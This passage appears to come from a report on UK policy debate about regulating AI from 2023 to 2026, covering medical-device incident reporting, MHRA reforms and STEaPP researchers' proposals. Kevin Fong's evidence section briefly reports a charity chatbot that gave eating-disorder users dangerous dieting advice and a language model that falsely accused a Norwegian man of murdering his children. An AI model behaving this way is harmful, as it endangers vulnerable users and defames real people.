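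In another scenario, a pregnant woman arrived in labour with a spinal implant that sent electrical signals to her spinal cord and used AI to adjust to her posture. She probably needed a caesarean section, and the team had no information about the implant. The group focused on the medicine they knew and set the technical questions aside. That may well be the best way to care for the patient at the time, but representatives of standards bodies worried that nobody would record the case as an adverse event, and the clinicians agreed that a report was unlikely.

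In a study by Straw and colleagues, one participant said that "99.9% of clinicians wouldn't expect a device to fail", and others agreed that they would be very unlikely to suspect one. Yet when they were given a scenario in which a device might be compromised, most groups wanted to switch it off altogether. Both reactions make sense for people who can't check a device themselves, but they create problems for regulators. Clinicians won't report a device they never suspect, and switching one off altogether may cause harm that a more limited response would avoid.

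The discussions revealed other barriers to reporting. Clinicians said they had no time. Participants disagreed about whether reporting was compulsory. Manufacturers said that commercial confidentiality limited what they could share, and that they often could not reproduce a fault even when they got the device back.

Evidence also disappears. One clinician described a 35-year-old diabetic patient who died unexpectedly while using an insulin pump. The clinician asked the coroner whether the pump could have contributed, but the patient's husband had already thrown it away. In another case, a surgeon performed an emergency caesarean on the wrong woman after signals from two fetal monitors were mixed up.

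Clinicians wanted manufacturers to monitor the devices they had sold, while manufacturers held clinicians responsible for the outcomes of patients with implanted devices. Manufacturers also feared that publicising every minor software bug would frighten patients and lead to expensive, unnecessary recalls. The clinicians have the better argument on routine surveillance, because a manufacturer can compare thousands of devices and a doctor sees only a few. But manufacturers usually don't know what happened to the patients, so they need information from hospitals to do this monitoring.

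Straw and colleagues recommended that hospitals treat a cyberattack as a major clinical incident, like a terrorist attack or extreme weather, with action cards and a plan for which patients to treat first. They wanted medical schools and hospitals to provide training on digital devices, and more research into the symptoms that failing devices cause. They also suggested that manufacturers could write short "how-to" cards for staff, and that the MHRA could visit hospitals and medical schools to explain how to report problems.

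These measures are cheap and reasonable, but they don't address all the barriers the workshop found. Training may lead more doctors to suspect a device, but it won't give them time to fill in a form. The list also leaves out a suggestion from the insulin pump case to collect devices after a death, which might help investigators more than another training module.

The researchers invited participants through their own professional networks, so people who already cared about digital risks were probably overrepresented. Patients were not among the listed groups. Nobody recorded audio or video, so the analysis depends on the scribes' notes. The figure of 99.9% was one person's impression, and the cases were anecdotes that the researchers did not investigate. The study shows that such harms can plausibly happen and go unreported, but not how common they are.

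### What UK regulators have done since

Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to meet more explicit requirements on post-market surveillance, the collection and reporting of evidence on a device's safety after it goes on sale. They must periodically review their data for signs that a device may be unsafe and consider corrective action to prevent further serious incidents, according to the law firm Brabners in *MHRA to change medical device post-market surveillance requirements*. The changes go back to an independent safety review in 2020 and an MHRA consultation in 2021, so the idea predates the white paper.

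The new rules place more of the routine work on manufacturers, as the clinicians at the workshop wanted. The heart monitor company would have to look for patterns in complaints and incidents. Because its product is connected, it could also check every recording it receives for unusual results. But it would not know which patients later had strokes unless hospitals told it, and the duties on manufacturers do little to make hospitals report more.

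The MHRA has also run trials through the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for AI medical devices that it launched in 2024. Manufacturers and regulators use it to learn how to test and supervise products that existing rules don't suit. Applications for a third phase opened on 6 October 2026. It will focus on post-market surveillance and managing devices safely throughout their life, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). This focus is close to the gap between approval and reporting in the heart monitor example. But a sandbox can handle only a few products at a time, and the rest of the market benefits only if the MHRA turns the lessons into general rules.

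The government has mostly relied on existing law and further guidance to address bias and explainability. It argued in MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a reply to the Regulatory Horizons Council, that the general safety requirements already cover bias, and it promised guidance on the details. It also accepted that manufacturers should say how far users can interpret and question a device's output. The white paper's complaint will remain partly unanswered until the guidance is specific enough for a manufacturer to follow.

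In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). About 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance, although new surveillance rules had already been in force for about six months. Respondents to such calls are not a random sample, but the results suggest that the new rules had not settled concerns about surveillance.

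The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It proposed that new AI models start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation later. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The commission also called for continuous monitoring of devices in use, a way for the public to look up safety information about them, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

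Several other proposals deal with problems that REG-MEDTECH had described four years earlier. The commission found that manufacturers themselves classify many AI products as Class I, so regulators know little about the risks, and it wants a better classification system. It also wants the MHRA to be able to authorise changes in advance, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The heart monitor company, for example, might agree beforehand what kinds of retraining it may do and what tests each new version must pass, including tests on younger women. If a version passed, the company could release it without a new review. This would probably be safer than letting the company decide alone whether a change is significant, if the tests cover the right patients.

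The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA committed to issuing draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026 and consulting on classification from 2027. A full timetable is due by spring 2027. The MHRA's strategy to 2030 also includes a planned Centre for AI and Digital Health, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Until the new rules are in place, manufacturers have to classify their products under the existing ones.

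Liability is also unsettled. The commission suggests that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should spell out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden. However, a harmed patient is not a party to these contracts. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, has been preparing a statement on who is liable when AI causes harm. The taskforce does not regard an AI system as a legal person in England and Wales, according to *AI in healthcare*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson. A claimant therefore has to find a person or organisation to hold responsible, which is the difficulty the white paper described.

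The commission would also improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems to the MHRA. According to minutes from the National AI Commission, its members discussed in December 2025 how to give people better feedback on the incidents they report, and whether healthcare providers could monitor devices at all. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, thought the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI safely. The clinicians at the 2023 workshop had given reasons to doubt that it did, and more detailed duties for manufacturers won't by themselves give hospitals the staff they need for monitoring.

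## STEaPP and the UK debate on AI, 2023 to 2026

In Britain, makers of medical devices have to show that their products are safe before selling them, but most other uses of AI face no such check. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that very few rules cover how companies develop, sell or buy AI outside safety-critical fields like medicine. He said large areas such as recruitment have no regulator of their own (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). Several STEaPP staff have joined the debate over what should fill this gap, mostly as individuals, and their proposals are less developed than the department's research on devices.

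### The choice facing the government

In a 2023 white paper, the UK government chose to regulate the context in which people use AI rather than the technology itself. Existing regulators would apply the shared principles of safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision) in their own fields. This approach makes sense because the same software can be harmless in a shop and dangerous in a hospital. But some problems can fall outside every regulator's remit. At least 13 regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

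General-purpose models fit this plan badly, because one company trains a model that thousands of others build into their products. The technology ministry, DSIT, consulted on its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and in its reply examined the case for giving new responsibilities to the developers of the most capable models. Ministers later promised a bill but kept delaying it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic overview of British policy, cites a Guardian report from June 2025 on one of these delays.

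Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator on 14 September 2026. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it described the existing law as patchy and confused. It objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

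Ministers were unenthusiastic about legislating. Breese (2026) reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement, because developers who train on unlicensed material mainly risk being sued. Buyers knew of no British law aimed specifically at frontier models.

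At the Labour Party conference in September 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to make AI a priority. Breese reported that a new global code would follow, meant to capture the benefits of AI while being "clear-eyed about its risks".

### Mulgan's case for an observatory

Geoff Mulgan took up a UCL chair in collective intelligence, public policy and social innovation in February 2020, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Sir Geoff Mulgan*. *Geoff Mulgan* (2025), a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA, places the post in STEaPP. He previously ran Nesta, the foundation that promoted anticipatory regulation.

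In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed an international body to collect and analyse facts about AI. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988 to give governments scientific information, but wanted the observatory to work much faster.

The observatory would start with a database of incidents, such as AI helping someone create a dangerous pathogen. Each entry would follow a standard format, recording what the system was for, how people used it, how its developer trained and tested it, and what happened. The observatory would also keep a register of the most important systems, chosen by how many people they affect, how long people spend with them and how much is at stake.

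Its other work would be closer to that of a research institute. It would bring together data on spending and uses, run working groups on subjects such as jobs, education and healthcare, and draft model laws for countries to adapt. An annual report would include forecasts, mainly of technologies likely to arrive within two to three years. Governments would be the main users, but scientists would do most of the work, with contributions from thousands of experts and citizens.

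Mulgan and colleagues put the observatory before stricter regulation for two reasons. The first is that governments can't sensibly regulate what they don't understand, and companies keep much of the relevant information secret. The second is that countries want different things from AI rules. China had proposed banning language models whose output threatened state power, while the US was likely to want as much freedom as possible. Such governments might still agree on what is happening, and the observatory would leave each of them to decide how to respond. In a shorter version, *The world needs a global AI observatory*, Mulgan and colleagues call it "the most feasible step".

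The observatory was not meant to replace regulators. In a June 2023 essay for Noema magazine, Mulgan and Siddarth predicted many kinds of AI regulator, often with broad powers, because detailed rules would not keep up. They also complained that Britain was still hoping existing regulators could cope without new laws or institutions.

The political argument is persuasive, but the comparison with climate science overlooks the problem of access to data. Scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, whereas the observatory would need records that AI companies hold, and an advisory body cannot force companies to hand them over. Mulgan and colleagues suggest incentives for whistleblowers, which would help in some cases, but a reliable incident database probably needs national laws that make reporting compulsory. In that case, some regulation would have to come before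 the observatory or at the same time.

They also go too far in calling shared facts a "necessary condition" for more serious regulation, since the EU passed its AI Act without an observatory. Birtwistle told the committee in 2025 that knowledge of current AI risks was mature, and that there had been two international reports on AI safety. This is a good answer to Mulgan's argument for familiar harms such as discriminatory hiring software, but the argument is stronger for new capabilities, which outsiders know least about.

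Some policy institutes have taken up the proposal. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation that published the proposal, cites it in *Soft Law in International AI Governance* and treats an observatory as the most important part of its own governance framework. The council also recommended an observatory to the UN's technology envoy in *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). No official British document appears to cite Mulgan's version. The basic idea was not new. Mulgan and Siddarth themselves wrote that people had discussed an IPCC for AI for several years.

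### Fong's evidence to Parliament

Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October 2025, alongside Birtwistle and Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton. The committee's chair introduced Fong as STEaPP's chair of public engagement and innovation. The witness list described him as a broadcaster, because he co-presents *The Artificial Human*, a BBC podcast. He drew on medical practice and interviews for the podcast in his answers, and did not present the department's research.

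Asked whether AI in healthcare needs its own rules, Fong said "absolutely". People in medicine learned from thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960, that weak regulation can lead to irreversible harm on a large scale. He thought AI in medicine needed the same caution.

Fong was less sure who should be responsible when a doctor relies on AI. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity have long suggested diagnoses, but doctors remain responsible for interpreting the trace and train for years to understand the technology's limits. Nobody can explain how some AI systems reach their answers, so Fong thought responsibility would need a new framework. Explanation may matter less than he implied. Anaesthetists can responsibly use drugs whose workings scientists do not fully understand because trials have shown what the drugs do and at what dose. Good evidence of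 how an AI system performs could likewise let doctors use it responsibly, as long as someone keeps checking its performance after the software changes.

Fong's main concern outside medicine was software that can pass for a human. An American eating disorders charity had deployed a chatbot that told people how to restrict calories and measure their body fat, which is dangerous advice for its users. In another case, a Norwegian man asked a language model about himself. The answer correctly named his town and got his children's ages roughly right, but falsely stated that he had murdered two of them and tried to kill the third. The company behind the model said little when he complained, and he took legal action.

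These cases led Fong to ask whether regulators could still follow their usual practice of writing rules only after companies have released a technology and its harms have become obvious, since AI may spread too fast for that. But he also wanted AI's economic benefits, and reasoned that if Britain became less cautious to get them, it would need some way to contain the failures. He suggested regulatory sandboxes, which the MHRA uses in its AI Airlock, but did not propose how to design one.

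A sandbox would do little to help the Norwegian man. It can contain a product during a trial, but that chatbot was already open to the public, and a trial could easily miss a false story about one private person. He needed the company to have a legal duty to respond, and an authority able to enforce it. Fong recognised this elsewhere in his evidence, when he asked how to give regulators the "teeth" to get people redress from some of the largest businesses in history.

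He also said that an Oxford Internet Institute survey had found that 72% of people wanted more regulation. The figure seems to be the one Birtwistle had just given from the Ada Lovelace Institute's research, but Birtwistle had described it slightly differently, as the share of people who said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

Fong took part in the inquiry, but it is difficult to show that he changed its outcome. The committee held ten oral evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Its demand for duties on developers is closer to Birtwistle's first recommendation, to manage risks "upstream with those building the tech", than to Fong's sandboxes. Alex Sobel, who chaired the committee by the time it reported, said that no country had an approach fit for purpose (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights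 risks*, 2026). Fong had also doubted that Britain could learn much from other jurisdictions, but the committee could easily have reached that view without him.

### Other work in the department

Roser Pujadas has proposed a doctoral project on what happens when AI becomes part of the internet's infrastructure. UCL's advertisement for the project, *The infrastructuralisation of AI*, lists STEaPP as the lead department and Pujadas as lead supervisor. Websites and apps already exchange data about their users through cookies, tracking pixels and software interfaces. AI built into these connections can select in real time which advertisement or post a person sees, without that person knowing the AI is there.

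The student would examine how this affects personalised content, false news and political polarisation, and whether companies use techniques such as synthetic (artificially generated) data to get around regulation. The student would read public technical documents closely to work out how the systems fit together. That can show what a system is built to do, but not necessarily how a company uses it. The project is so far a research question with no published results.

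In *AI tools as science policy advisers* (2023), Chris Tyler, Akerlof and colleagues considered how language models might help the people who advise politicians on science. Tyler was at STEaPP in 2024 and had once been a science adviser in the House of Commons. The article highlights two uses, synthesising evidence and drafting policy briefs, according to a summary of the same title by CSET, an American research centre. In the Copyright Clearance Center's *Government Policy, Science Research, and Machine Authors* (2024), Tyler said such a tool would have saved him a great deal of time when he was planning committee inquiries. The Australian Academy of Science cites the article in a discussion paper on AI and science, but no official British document appears to cite it.

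Irina Brass, whose research is the most relevant to how rules should change over time, has concentrated on medical devices in her work on AI and seems to have published no submission on general AI regulation. STEaPP does not appear to have made one as a department either.

### What their arguments imply for British policy

None of these researchers has published a comparison of the three options open to the government, so the implications are a matter of inference.

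Fong's evidence supports keeping specialist regulators where they are strong, as in medicine. It offers less support for the rest of the 2023 approach, because a principle such as accountability is of little use to someone who can't get an answer from the company. Mulgan's case for pooling information also applies within Britain. If one model has a flaw that affects banks, employers and schools, each regulator may see only a few complaints and miss the pattern. A shared national incident database and more staff would help. Regulators told the committee in February 2026 that they needed closer cooperation and more funding, according to Computer Weekly.

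A dedicated law could require companies to report, which Mulgan's observatory has no power to do. His reasoning suggests starting with duties to report incidents and register important systems, and giving the regulator broad powers instead of a long list of detailed rules. Brass and Sowell's adaptive model would add fixed dates for reviewing the law against those reports. Fong wants medicine to keep its own rules, so the new regulator would also need to let the MHRA apply its expertise.

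Burnham's global code looks closest to Mulgan's proposed observatory because both are international, but the code would set out how countries or companies should behave, while the observatory would collect facts. The code could lay much of the groundwork for the observatory if countries agreed on a common format for incident reports and a place to send them. If they agreed only on general aims, it would add to what Mulgan and Siddarth called "vague hand-wringing" by international bodies. Britain has little reason to wait for the G20 before collecting its own evidence. A domestic reporting duty would be useful even if the talks failed, and it would give British negotiators a working example to offer.
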